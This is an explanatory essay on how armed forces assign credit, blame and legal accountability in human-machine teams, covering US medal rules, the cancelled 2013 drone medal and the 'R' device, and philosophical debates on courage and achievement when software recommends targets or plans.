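# Credit and Blame in Military Human-Machine Teams

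## What do credit, blame and accountability mean in a military?

Armed forces reward their members with medals, promotion and reputation, and punish them with reprimands, dismissal and trial. Both practices depend on working out what a particular person did, risked, knew or decided. That has become harder as more military action comes from human-machine teams, in which people and automated systems produce a result together. An example is a drone, its crew and the software that helped to find the target. Lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and officers write about how to share credit and blame in these teams, and they often use the same words to mean different things.

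An imaginary strike helps to distinguish credit, blame and accountability. An analyst watching drone video reports that men are loading rockets onto a lorry. A program combines the report with phone and radar data and puts the lorry at the top of a list of recommended targets. An officer at a headquarters reads the entry and approves it. A drone crew several thousand kilometres away fires the missile. The question is then who should get a medal if the lorry was full of rockets, and whom the service should punish if it was full of people fleeing a village.

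### Cause, credit, blame, accountability and liability

A party made a causal contribution if the strike would have gone differently without it. By that test the program may matter more than anyone, since the officer might never have looked at this lorry without the list. The crew may matter least, because another crew on the same shift would have fired the same missile. (The test has known trouble with replaceable people. The crew did, after all, fire it.)

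Credit is recognition for a good outcome, whether formal, like a medal, or informal, like a good reputation. It depends only loosely on how much the recipient contributed to the outcome, and the most prestigious medals depend instead on how much danger the recipient faced.

Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. Suppose the men were loading pipes, and nobody could have told pipes from rockets from that height. The analyst's report contributed to people's deaths, but the analyst did nothing wrong. An officer who approves the entry without reading it is at fault even if the lorry did hold rockets, though few people would then ask whether the officer was at fault.

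Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and it can exist without personal fault. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a captain who is asleep in her cabin when negligence on board causes a collision. Her superiors relieve her of command, and nobody has to show that she made a mistake that night. Filler's explanation still involves some fault, because he says leaders lose their posts for failing to build crews that act responsibly without constant supervision. He also separates accountability from traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached an output. Even if a log showed that the program ranked the lorry first because of a wrongly matched phone number, somebody would still have to answer for relying on that ranking.

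Liability is exposure, under stated rules, to a legal sanction or a duty to pay. Because the rules are specific, liability and blame do not always coincide. Colleagues may blame an officer whose carelessness is not a legal offence, and a state may owe reparation for a breach that no court could attribute to one person.

"Responsibility" can mean nearly any of these. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) separate two legal senses of the word: the duties people must meet in future to act lawfully, and who answers for a violation once it has happened. They note that states have argued at length about the duties and much less about who answers for a violation.

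The program can help to cause a good or a bad strike, and it can gain or lose a reputation, which will affect its maker's orders, but it can't answer for anything it does. According to Bo and colleagues, states in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons have agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

### What earns credit

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Military Decorations and Awards Program* (2016), in its July 2024 text, ranks forms of credit by priority. Recognition for valour comes first, followed by awards for achievement and then campaign medals, which reward participation. Promotion is handled separately.

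Valour means heroism beyond normal expectations, in direct combat, with exposure to the enemy and personal risk. Five decorations, including the Medal of Honor and the Silver Star, reward only valour. The definition doesn't require the act to succeed, so a brave act that fails could still qualify. In August 2026 three retired Marines received upgraded valour awards for their conduct after the 2021 suicide bombing at Kabul airport. One of them kept controlling the crowd from an exposed position, according to Air University's *Photo Gallery*. Nobody in the lorry strike could receive such an award, however well they did their work.

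For achievement awards, small letters on the medal show the circumstances in which it was earned. A "C" stands for combat conditions and requires the recipient to have personally faced hostile action or a significant risk of it. Serving in a combat zone is not enough by itself. An "R" stands for remote impact, and the Pentagon introduced it after cancelling a separate medal for drone crews and others who fought from a distance. Its recipients must have used a weapon system hands-on, or done some other "warfighting" activity, with a direct and immediate effect on an operation and without being in significant danger.

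The drone crew is the obvious candidate for an "R". The analyst and the approving officer are less certain candidates, because their eligibility depends on how broadly a reviewer reads "other warfighting activities". The wording also favours work that makes something happen. The department allows the "R" only for a specific achievement, never for sustained service, and its examples of impact are the outcome of an engagement or the effects on a target. An analyst who spends three years correctly reporting that lorries are *not* targets fits these criteria poorly, although this may be the most valuable work anyone in the team does.

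Campaign medals need no recommendation. The service checks a member's records against rules based on personal risk, hardship and degree of participation, and gives the medals to people who deployed to the area where the combat took place. A crew flying from a base at home would ordinarily get a lesser service medal for supporting the same operation. The Distinguished Service Medal also ranks above the Silver Star, even though only the Silver Star requires valour.

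Promotion depends on a person's whole record, in which a single strike is at most one entry. No rule requires a person to have faced danger to be promoted. Promotion may therefore be the form of credit best suited to analysts and staff officers, whose good judgment shows only over years.

Credit can also be withdrawn. The Department of Defense says that a decoration should be revoked if facts come to light that would have prevented the award. A medal for destroying rockets, for example, might be revoked if it turned out that there were no rockets.

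### What brings blame

A reprimand, one of the lighter formal measures, is a written censure for failing to meet established standards. The Arkansas National Guard's *Letters/Memoranda of Reprimand* (2025) distinguishes administrative reprimands from punitive ones, but where the letter is filed matters more than its type. According to U.S. Army guidance for soldiers, a copy in the unit's local file is removed at the soldier's next posting, while a copy in the permanent file can block promotion or end a career.

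Removal from command is much more serious, but it doesn't require proof of misconduct. Under the U.S. Navy's *Officer Detachment for Cause* (2007), a superior may remove a commanding officer for loss of confidence if the superior can explain that loss and support it with facts. An admiral must normally agree. Officers below command have more protection. For example, an engineering officer who prepares for an assessment and fails it should keep the post, unless the officer was grossly negligent, completely disregarded the job, or kept performing badly after counselling. The Navy treats removal as an administrative step and generally doesn't allow it as a substitute for discipline, but it stays on the officer's record and counts against them in later promotion decisions. The U.S. Army's *Relief for Cause* has similar grounds: misconduct, poor judgment, or inability to do the job.

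The Department of Defense's *Nonjudicial Punishment Procedure* places nonjudicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial, between administrative measures and a court-martial.

A court martial is a criminal trial under military law, and in the lorry case the most likely charge would be dereliction of duty. Under the Department of Defense text of that offence, prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew of it or reasonably should have, and failed in it wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. If they allege that someone died as a result, they must prove that too. Incompetence is a defence, and in *United States v. Nelson* the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals quotes the rule that a person who fails through ineptitude is not derelict. This could matter a good deal where software is involved, because an officer who tried and failed to understand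 why the program favoured the lorry might have a defence that an officer who never looked would not have.

War-crimes trials and claims against states turn on international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties bear directly on a strike:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
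- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps beforehand to verify the target and spare civilians.

The proportionality judgment concerns what the attacker could foresee, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, states explicitly. Civilian deaths alone therefore don't prove a breach, and an attack that happened to kill nobody may still have been unlawful.

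A war-crimes conviction usually requires a culpable state of mind as well as a breach of the law. Bo and colleagues write that people can be liable if they use a weapon intending to attack protected people or objects, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and international law has no separate crime of failing to take precautions. An officer who carelessly approved the lorry as a target, but honestly believed it held rockets, would probably never be tried for a war crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be tried for crimes that others committed if they failed to prevent or punish those crimes.

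A state is responsible when someone whose conduct counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. For individuals, more must be shown as the penalty grows. People can be removed from their posts because superiors have lost confidence in them, and they can be court-martialled for neglect, but a war crime conviction generally requires intent or knowledge. So a person can play a large part in a terrible strike and face nothing worse than the end of their career. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems due but nobody meets even the usual conditions for it.

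### Three kinds of team

What people in a team can fairly answer for depends on which choices they still had. The crew of a remotely operated weapon has nearly all of them. They choose the target, the time and the place, and they can wait, look again or break off. This is still true when other parts of the weapon are automated. The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. Working at a distance removes the danger to the crew, and therefore their claim to a valour award, but they still make the same decisions. Filler points out that distance can also give them more time to verify.

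A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options for people to approve. The lorry strike pairs one with a remotely operated weapon. On paper the human choices are all still there: the officer can reject the recommendation, ask for more evidence or do nothing. The ICRC holds accordingly that the people using such a system must comply with the law, and not the system itself. David Deptula, a retired American general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew the line in the same place when he told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the "kill chain" or controls it. (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

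That line is less clear in practice than it sounds. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander with ninety seconds to decide, who must answer for AI-derived recommendations that the commander neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. Under such conditions, approval may be a choice only in form. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, further blurs the line. Filler gives this bias little weight as an excuse. He compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on an unverified report, which officers already know not to do. The comparison seems fair when an officer has the time and means to verify the output, but it is harder to apply when the officer has ninety seconds and no second source.

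An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Its sensors compare the surroundings with a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The technology can be as crude as a landmine, which meets the ICRC's definition. Some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they detect a target, also meet it. Some weapons are autonomous only in certain modes, so the same device may belong to different kinds of team at different times. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition in a UN expert group's draft report.

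People make most of the remaining choices when they activate the weapon: whether to use it, against which target profile, over what area and for how long. In most present uses, a supervisor can also step in, and the targets are things like incoming missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. But the user doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. It treats each attack as beginning at activation, though others disagree.

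Lorries show how demanding that is. An army may requisition a civilian lorry to carry troops, which makes it a lawful target only while it is carrying them. A similar lorry on the same road may be carrying a family. If an autonomous weapon struck one of these lorries, the officer who activated the weapon would have to answer for hitting a vehicle that nobody on the officer's side had looked at.

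## Why was the American drone medal cancelled?

The Distinguished Warfare Medal lasted two months, and nobody received it. Leon Panetta, then the US Secretary of Defense, announced it on 13 February 2013 for people who influenced combat from a distance, such as drone crews and cyber specialists. His successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled it on 15 April. Most of the medal's prominent opponents agreed that these people deserved recognition, but objected to ranking the medal above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which is awarded to troops wounded or killed in action.

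### The medal and its rank

According to Garamone's *Hagel eliminates Distinguished Warfare Medal* (2013), Panetta said that people who did outstanding remote work should get a medal, but that the existing medals "simply did not recognize that kind of contribution". The new medal required a single act of extraordinary achievement. According to American Forces Press Service's *DOD releases criteria for new Distinguished Warfare Medal*, the act had to involve hands-on use of a weapon system, or another activity with a direct and immediate effect on an operation against a target. The act could have taken place any time since 11 September 2001, and the person could have been inside or outside the combat zone.

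The medal was open to more than drone crews. In *New Medal Recognizes Changing Face of Conflict, Official Says* (Garamone, 2013), Juliet Beyler, a Pentagon personnel official, said that it might go to a drone operator who destroyed a particular military target, someone involved in a cyber attack on such a target, or someone who directed troops on a battlefield from elsewhere.

Officials meant the medal to be rare. A senior commander had to certify the effect of the recipient's act, and only the secretary of the recipient's service could approve the award. Enlisted airmen who received the medal also gained five points towards promotion.

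The criteria excluded valour. An official quoted by MilitarySpot said this was to keep the medal from detracting from the Medal of Honor, the service crosses and the Silver Star, which are reserved for valour. The Pentagon had therefore foreseen part of the trouble, but it still ranked the new medal immediately below the Distinguished Flying Cross, which rewards heroism or extraordinary achievement in flight, and immediately above the Bronze Star. Beyler defended the ranking by comparing the medal with the Distinguished Flying Cross, since both reward a single incident.

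But the Bronze Star can also be awarded for valour, in which case it carries a "V". A drone operator's medal would therefore have outranked some medals for bravery under fire.

### From protest to cancellation

The Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), an association with about two million members, was the first group to object to the medal. Its head, John Hamilton, a Marine rifleman wounded in Vietnam, accepted that people far from the fight were affecting it in real time. But he said in a statement from the VFW (2013) that medals troops could earn only in direct combat "must mean more than medals awarded in the rear".

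On 19 February the Pentagon announced that it would keep the medal's rank. A week later Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman and former Marine, introduced a House bill to lower it, and Nextgov's *Senate Bill Targets Drone and Cyber Medal* (2013) reported a matching bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators. Congressman Joe Wilson collected 48 co-signatures on a letter to Hagel. Hagel still refused. He told the VFW that the medal was at the appropriate level, and his spokesman said the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, had recommended it unanimously, according to *Hagel Will Not Reduce Drone Medal's Precedence* (2013).

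Hagel gave way within days. KPBS's *US Senators Send Letter To Hagel Urging 'Drone Medal' Demotion* (2013) reported that 22 senators had signed a letter opposing the medal's rank by 11 March. On 12 March the Pentagon stopped production of the medal, for which no one had yet been nominated, and announced a review under General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The leaders of 19 veterans' and military organisations wrote to President Obama the same day to keep up the pressure. They said in the letter, published by the VFW (2013), that the medal's rank had "created a huge morale problem within the ranks".

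The review was supposed to consider only the medal's rank, not whether to eliminate it, according to *Hagel Orders Review of Drone Medal Ranking* (Shane, 2013). Yet on 9 April the Joint Chiefs, who had unanimously recommended the medal, advised Hagel to drop it and instead create a small device to pin on existing medals. Two days later Hagel, a Vietnam combat veteran, told a House hearing that the medal's rank was "a concern to any veteran", according to *Hagel Decision Next Week on Drone Medal* (2013). He adopted the Joint Chiefs' advice the following Monday.

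Hagel said publicly that the review had confirmed the need to recognise remote work, but that "misconceptions regarding the precedence of the award were distracting from its original purpose" (quoted in Nextgov, 2013). This explanation was a little strange, because the veterans' organisations were right when they complained in their letter that the medal outranked the Purple Heart and the Bronze Star with "V". Some people may have mistakenly believed that it also outranked the Silver Star.

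His memorandum of 15 April gave a clearer reason. Hagel wrote that a device would reserve the existing combat medals for those "who incur the physical risk and hardship of combat", perform acts of valour, or are wounded or killed, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. This explains why he wanted to mark remote work separately, but not why he abolished the medal instead of lowering its rank, which would have kept the combat medals just as exclusive. Hunter had called reordering the medals "a simple fix", according to Vote Smart's *Hunter responds to DoD drone medal review* (2013).

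The most likely reason for replacing the medal with a device is that a device takes the rank of the medal it is attached to, so nobody has to decide how remote achievement in general should rank. A device can also be used to reward both lesser and greater achievements. The VFW had asked only for a lower rank, but it welcomed the cancellation.

### Was the objection sound?

Two complaints about the medal were mixed together in 2013, and the one that moved Congress was only about its rank. Carl Levin and James Inhofe, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that they were "supportive of this new medal" in a letter published by HuffPost (2013). Joe Manchin, a sponsor of the Senate bill, said in *Military Medal Precedence* that he had "absolutely no objection" to its creation (Congressional Record for Manchin, 2013).

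Others disliked the idea of any such medal. StrategyPage's *The Distinguished Warfare Medal Is Demoted* (2013) described troops and veterans who were aghast that officials had created it in the first place, and critics nicknamed it the "Nintendo Medal". As a general principle this is hard to defend. If an achievement without danger deserved no medal, the services would also have to abolish the Meritorious Service Medal and most uses of the commendation medals. A narrower complaint, that a medal with "warfare" in its name should go to people who go to war, is easier to sustain. (Whether someone can show courage without facing danger is a further question.)

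In one version of the complaint about rank, Manchin told the Senate that troops earn the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart through "acts of valor and heroism on the battlefield". That was mostly wrong. Beyler said that only 2.4 percent of Bronze Stars carried a "V" for valor, and a Purple Heart requires a wound, whatever the recipient was doing at the time. Congress had also placed the Purple Heart just below the Bronze Star in 1985, so a wounded soldier's medal already ranked below one that officers could earn through good staff work.

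The other version appealed to danger, and it holds up better. In 2013 a Bronze Star went only to people who were drawing imminent danger pay at the time, Stars and Stripes reported, so even the staff officer had served somewhere dangerous. But Blair, a commentator quoted in *New medal for modern warfare sparks strong reaction*, asked how much the risk really differed "between 10,000 feet and 10,000 miles". A crew flying far above any realistic threat counted as being in combat, while a Predator drone firing a missile counted as combat support.

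The Legion of Merit is a harder case for the critics. It ranks above the Distinguished Flying Cross, and recipients need not have faced any danger. While still defending the new medal, Hagel told the VFW that several awards for achievement without valour already outranked the Bronze Star. Manchin replied that such awards recognise long and distinguished service, whereas the new medal rewarded a single act. He was right about the usual practice; the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, for instance, received a Legion of Merit for his time in command. But current Department of Defense rules also allow the Legion of Merit to reward one specific achievement, and it is not obvious why length of service should matter. If a drone pilot's award must rank below an award for a rifleman's wound because the pilot was safe, then so must a Legion of Merit given to a colonel for three good years at the Pentagon,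 yet Manchin didn't propose to demote that medal.

The existing order of medals did not follow the critics' rule. Their best argument was about morale, and Manchin supplied the history for it. In 1943 American infantrymen resented the Air Medal, which aircrews received for meritorious achievement while the infantry suffered the heaviest losses. General George Marshall told President Roosevelt that the Air Medal had had "an adverse reaction on the ground troops", and the army got the Bronze Star, first proposed as the "Ground Medal". Troops compare their medals with other people's, and those who take the greatest risks can feel slighted even when a new order of medals is no less consistent than the old one. Seventy years later, the response to this concern was to cancel the drone medal rather than create another.

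The Pentagon has since moved the Bronze Star closer to what its defenders said it was, by requiring every recipient to have faced the kind of personal danger that a "C" requires on other medals. The medal still does not require valour. On 29 May 2026, Major Joshua Grover and Senior Master Sergeant Jeremy Roe, two leaders of a fighter generation squadron, received Bronze Stars for leadership and meritorious service on a deployment (Franklin, 2026, *Two 480th Fighter Generation Squadron leaders earn Bronze Star Medals*).

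### The "R" device

Hagel asked for the details of the new device within 90 days, but his successor, Ashton Carter, did not approve it until 7 January 2016. It was a small bronze "R" for "remote". By then the military was short of drone operators, and many of its existing operators complained of low morale and long hours. According to a Pentagon memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon Award to Recognize US Drone Operators*, distinct recognition became more necessary as the impact of remote operations grew.

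Carter introduced the "C" at the same time and restricted the "V" to valour. The same act can't earn both a "C" and an "R", because the "C" requires danger and the "R" rules it out. The cancelled medal neither required danger nor excluded it, so a cyber operator at a base under rocket fire could have qualified for it, but would not qualify for an "R".

The services have sometimes described eligibility for the "C" device differently. The U.S. Army's *New combat-related devices authorized for decorations* explained that soldiers could receive a "C" without being personally engaged if enemy action occurred in the area where they served. The Air Force told its members that they must have come under fire or engaged the enemy with direct and lethal fire at the risk of grave danger.

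The Air Force also set a stricter standard for the "R" than the Pentagon's general wording, according to the Air Reserve Personnel Center's *Award Devices*. Candidates must work in drones, cyber, space, or intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Neither normal duty nor an accumulation of minor acts counts. Examples that do count are achieving a strategic objective and saving lives on the ground. The crew in the lorry strike would probably need more than an accurate missile, but they might qualify if the rockets had been about to hit a friendly base.

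The "R" device is much easier to get approved than the cancelled medal was. A wing commander can authorise it on the Meritorious Service Medal and the two medals below it, whereas the cancelled medal needed approval from the Secretary of the Air Force. The device can also go on the Legion of Merit and several joint service medals, but not on the Bronze Star, the Air Medal or the Distinguished Flying Cross.

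Reactions to the "R" device were quieter than in 2013. Carl Forsling, a retired Marine pilot, said in *Pentagon Debuts 'R' Award Device for Drone Warfare to Mixed Reviews* (Seck, 2016) that it was better to give an award at the appropriate level and mark it as being for a remote vehicle operation. Joshua Blanco, a former Army drone operator, thought the "R" did too little. "We save lives," he said. "I believe a medal is not asking too much." He added that Army drone operators do deploy, and that it is wrong to picture them in an easy chair.

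The services seem to have used the device sparingly at first, though no total for all of them appears to be public. In March 2017 the Army had not yet received a single request for either new letter, according to Stars and Stripes. Marine Corps Times (2018) counted 17 awards to Marines by August 2018. The Air Force gave its first five that July. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force awards first Remote device* describes one that went to a crew that had helped to watch an area for 74 days before identifying a known terrorist. The idea of a single achievement can be artificial in such cases, since the strike depended on more than two months of watching that would not have earned an "R" by itself. Secrecy also limits how much the award can help a crew's reputation. The crews' commander said that much of the world would never know the details of what they had done.

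### A campaign medal for people who stayed at home

An "R" rewards exceptional acts, so most remote crews will never get one. In 2019 the Air Force created the Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal for the rest. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal*, recipients must have served in a unit directly supporting an approved combat operation and personally used a weapon system, hands-on, in a way that directly and immediately affected that operation. "Hands-on" includes other activities that directly affected an engagement, so some intelligence analysts may qualify. One day's participation in an operation is enough, and service since 11 September 2001 counts. The first eight operations on the approved list include the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the campaign against Islamic State.

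The medal excludes anyone who deployed for the operation or faced hostile action or the risk of it. It is also only for the Air Force, so an Army operator such as Blanco could not receive it. It carries no promotion points. In *Here Are the Criteria for the Air Force's New Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal* (Pawlyk, 2019), an Air Force spokeswoman says that the "R" ranks above the medal in the order of precedence. The Air Force does not appear to have published how many people have received the medal.

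| | Distinguished Warfare Medal | "R" device | Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2013 (cancelled) | 2016 | 2019 |
| Rewards | One extraordinary act | One specific achievement | Hands-on part in a listed operation |
| Open to | All services | All services | Air Force |
| Covers acts since | September 2001 | January 2016 | September 2001 |
| Exposure to danger | Makes no difference | Disqualifies | Disqualifies |
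| Rank | Just above the Bronze Star | That of the medal it is on | Below awards with "R" |

Britain reached a different arrangement. Its Ministry of Defence extended the Operational Service Medal for the campaign in Iraq and Syria to people who contributed from outside the region, among them the crews of Reaper drones. Remote crews thus came under the same campaign medal as troops in the theatre, whereas the US Air Force made a separate one and barred anyone who had been in danger. (Ukraine has gone much further in rewarding effect, with a points system for its drone units.)

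The American rules have continued to change in minor ways. The Pentagon's July 2024 revision of its main instruction on decorations only updated an e-mail address and tidied some acronyms. The Army issued a new edition of its awards regulation, *AR 600–8–22* (2025), on 30 July 2025, and the renamed Department of War amended its manual on campaign medals, *DoWM 1348.33-V2* (2016), on 30 June 2026. Those texts are the starting point for anyone who needs the exact rules in force.

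Seck (2026) reports in *Navy unmanned vessel operators are now earning specialized badges* that the Navy's specialists in unmanned vessels can now earn the Craftmaster Insignia, a rare badge. Because the badge certifies skill, the Navy can award it without reopening the old dispute over whether remote operators were in danger or changed the course of a battle.

In February 2023, five airmen from a drone wing at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada received the Defense Superior Service Medal with "R" for their part in a complex strike the year before. According to *Hunters awarded Defense Superior Service Medals* (Munguia, 2023), this was the first time a drone crew had been recognized at the same level as the crew of a manned aircraft for a similar act. The Pentagon ranks this medal above the Purple Heart, the Bronze Star with "V" and the Distinguished Flying Cross, and therefore above the rank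 Panetta had chosen for his drone medal.

The veterans' organisations did not get what they asked for in 2013 on the medal's rank. A person who was never in danger can still receive a medal that ranks above one for bravery under fire, but the medal now carries an "R". "People in the military read ribbon stacks like a book," Forsling said, and they can see from the "R" that the wearer affected the fighting from somewhere safe. The Pentagon agreed to honour people for affecting combat remotely, sometimes with very senior medals, as long as nobody could mistake this for recognition of danger or valour.

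## What is there to honour when a machine does the work?

Some of the hostility to the American drone medal rested on the argument that military honour requires courage, courage requires personal danger, and operators of remote weapons face none, so they should not receive military honours. Philosophers disagree about every step. Software adds a further problem because it can replace the operator's skill as well as remove the danger.

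### Courage without danger

Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, defends the last two steps. He takes courage to be the ability to face and overcome fear, which requires something to be afraid of. An artillery crew may come under fire and a bomber may crash, but the pilot of a Predator drone will survive whatever happens to the aircraft. Sparrow thinks the loss extends to other martial virtues, the character traits that soldiers need in war. Loyalty means accepting risks and sacrifices for one's comrades, and drone crews face few of either. Mercy means sparing someone out of compassion, and he doubts that a video feed conveys enough of a person to arouse compassion.

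The first step is the weakest, at least as a claim about medals. Armed forces have long honoured achievements that involved no danger, and Sparrow himself mentions that drone operators had already received decorations for airmanship. His argument fits only awards for valour. He cares about courage mainly because he suspects that people who need it to fight will fight only for causes they believe in, and that risk-free war would remove this restraint. That might be a reason to limit the weapons, but not to deny a medal to someone who used one well.

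Jesse Kirkpatrick, another philosopher, attacked the other two steps. In *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, Sparrow (2015) summarises Kirkpatrick's argument that critics think only of bodily injury and so overlook the risks operators do run, including risks to their careers, relationships and mental health.

Sparrow conceded in reply that a well-armed enemy could fire cruise missiles at drone bases, and that reporting for duty would then take physical courage, though the janitors there would need just as much. He also accepted that some operators suffer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and that doing the job knowing this risk arguably takes significant courage. But medics and chaplains run the same kind of risk, and few people would call their courage martial.

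The size of the psychological risk is uncertain. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) cites a study in which 4.3 percent of participating Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe symptoms, compared with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment. Nelson et al. (2022) cite an Air Force figure of 6.2 percent. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral* quotes Joseph Chapa, a Predator pilot with a doctorate in philosophy, who thinks most crews are "emotionally engaged in their lethal work yet not ravaged by PTSD". The US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders a new study, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

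Moral courage, the willingness to do what is right despite the personal and social consequences, is a more promising basis for honour. Kirkpatrick argued that operators need it both to kill and to refuse to kill. Sparrow was cautious about attributing it to operators who kill, because a person who suffers afterwards may have had no qualms at the time, and may suffer partly because they remember having had none. Still, he found enough accounts of operators struggling with their decisions to accept that some of them show moral courage when they kill. He also thought this courage might count as martial, since doctors and aid workers don't have to choose to kill anyone.

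Refusing an order to fire on apparent civilians can end a career, so it takes moral courage too. Sparrow thought refusing was somewhat easier for drone crews than for infantry, because recordings make commanders careful and fear is less likely to cloud the crew's judgment. He also argued that if refusing to kill shows the most courage, the bravest people may be conscientious objectors and deserters, whose courage is hard to call martial. *Reply to Sparrow: Martial Courage – or Merely Courage?* (2015) continued the exchange.

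It is not clear why only martial courage should qualify for an award. A service could honour a brave refusal however philosophers classified it. The practical obstacle is the American "R" device, which requires a direct effect on an operation, and a crew that refused to fire would have none to report.

According to Kuennen's (2023) review of *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, Chapa rejects a fixed list of martial virtues and argues that good warriors need whatever qualities the defence of their community demands. An infantryman at Gettysburg and a drone crew today therefore need different qualities. Another reviewer, Cronshaw (2024), identifies practical wisdom as a virtue that drone crews especially need.

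Chapa also introduces the "judgment gap", the distance between where people apply their judgment and where it takes effect. A drone crew is thousands of kilometres from the target, but its judgment gap is small because it watches the scene and makes the final decision to fire almost in real time. He gives examples of crews who used this position to challenge questionable requests from troops on the ground. This is a good reason to honour drone crews, and probably a better one than psychological risk, but it depends on the crews exercising judgment. Chapa warns that AI could widen the gap.

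### Approving a winning plan

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, examine what happens to achievement when machines take over the skilled part of a job. They write about ordinary workplaces, and worry that automation will leave people with fewer chances to achieve anything through their work. An achievement gap is the result: something good happens, but no person did enough to deserve the credit. They propose weighing four things together:

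- The value of the output. Other things being equal, a more valuable result is a greater achievement.
- The person's causal contribution. It must be significant, and the result must not be mainly luck. Lottery winners cause their own wealth by buying a ticket, but they don't achieve it.
- The cost of the person's commitment, in effort, time, attention or stress. Past training counts, so a professional's comfortable marathon may be a greater achievement than an amateur's painful one.
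- Voluntariness. Doing something under compulsion usually makes it less of an achievement, though it can still be one.

Suppose an officer has to capture a bridge before the enemy fortifies it. Software proposes a plan, the officer approves it, and the brigade takes the bridge with few losses. The result is valuable, but all the officer did was approve the plan. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish "supervisory" work, in which people make the plan and machines carry it out, from "order-following" work, in which the machine makes the plan. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen formally outranks the software but is doing something close to order-following.

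Causal contribution is the hardest condition for the officer to meet. The attack would not have happened without the approval, but a lottery winner would not have won without buying a ticket either, and the win was still luck. The approval could be more than luck if the officer can tell good plans from bad ones. An officer who rejected four bad plans and approved the fifth has contributed something that the software could not, while one who would have approved all five has added nothing. The capture of the bridge looks the same in both cases, so a service that wanted to reward good approvals would need to look at the plans the officer rejected.

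Effort is easier to assess. Reading a plan takes much less work than devising one, although the officer's years of training may count if the officer used that training to judge the plan. The approval was probably voluntary, unless the officer had only ninety seconds and no practical alternative. Approving a plan can be an achievement, but usually a smaller one than making it.

Automation may take away some achievements without leaving the army as a whole with fewer to honour. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes the weak claim that automation creates some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it reduces opportunities for achievement overall. He argues that Danaher and Nyholm don't establish the strong claim, because automation may also make new achievements possible. In a headquarters, these might belong to the people who tested the software or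 found its blind spots. Scripter also thinks that workers who become subservient to a machine mainly lose autonomy rather than achievement.

### Following advice that nobody can explain

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. The program had calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui, a professional player whom AlphaGo had already beaten, said that humans never play such a move "because it's bad". The move proved crucial to AlphaGo's win in that game, and Lee called it creative and beautiful.

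In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson expects military decision-support systems to show what he calls "unpredictable brilliance". His example is a program that recommends sending a tank into a town, where commanders would normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable to enemy infantry in streets. The program may have calculated that the town has almost no enemy infantry and that the tank's speed and firepower will be decisive at a bridge on the far side. The commander, who can't see this reasoning, could easily defend following doctrine but might waste a great advantage by doing so. Accepting the recommendation would expose the tank's crew to what looks like a foolish risk.

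Simpson argues that the commander has only the system's general record to go on, and that the people who tested and authorised the system are responsible for that record. He concludes that a commander who uses the system as instructed is not to blame if the plan fails and, by the same reasoning, deserves no praise if it succeeds. This holds even when the system recommends what the commander would have chosen anyway. He predicts that this will lead to a "post-heroic era of warfare", in which soldiers who face danger can still show leadership at the lowest levels, but generals can no longer win fame for brilliant plans.

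Others think that relying on AI raises a person's potential blame while lowering the praise they might deserve. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports this influential view and traces it to Porsdam Mann and colleagues. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes such users as "losing on both sides". A reasonable explanation is that checking a plan properly is part of an officer's job, so an officer can be blamed for failing to do it but will rarely earn a medal for doing it. How people actually divide praise is a separate, experimental question.

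Simpson's conclusion about praise seems too strong. The person who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board only carried out moves shown on a screen and deserves no credit for Move 37, but a commander can refuse a system's recommendation. Simpson also points out that training can't fully predict how a system will perform, because a real enemy adapts. Somebody must therefore judge whether the system can still handle the situation. He gives this job to the commander and says that little remains to be done afterwards, but making that judgement may be most of the work when the enemy keeps changing tactics.

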